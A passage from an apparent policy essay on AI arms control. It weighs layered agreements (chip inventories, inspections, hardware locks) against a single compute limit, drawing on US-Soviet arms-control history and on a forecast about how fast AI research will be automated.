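Nuclear arms control supports the claim that a smaller, separate agreement can outlast a larger one. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other before launching long-range missiles. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending those warnings. An AI inspection agreement might similarly outlast a compute limit. If the limit had an 8% chance of breaking down each year and a separate inspection agreement had a 3% chance, the chance of breakdown within ten years would be 57% for the limit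 and 26% for the inspection agreement. A war over Taiwan would probably end both, so the real benefit of separating them would be smaller. Smaller agreements would not make the limit itself safer unless they built trust.

Layered agreements do much worse on speed. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in 1963 but did not sign a treaty with regular on-site inspections until 1987. Kokotajlo thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will be doing all AI research by the end of 2028. Even if this happens ten years later, the Cold War's pace would be too slow. Warnings, tests and hotlines also would not delay superintelligence.

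Governments could combine the two approaches by quickly signing small agreements that would make a large one possible at short notice. An inventory of chips is the obvious place to start. Kokotajlo points out that smuggling could leave even the Chinese government unsure where the country's chips are, so it could not prove that it had none hidden, even if it wanted a deal. Each government could start counting the chips on its own territory now, without asking the other for anything.

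Work on shared keys should also start early, even though they seem like the most ambitious layer and the one to add last. It may be impossible to add a lock to a chip made without one, and factories make more of these chips every month. The two countries could agree on a standard lock years before either lets the other hold a key.
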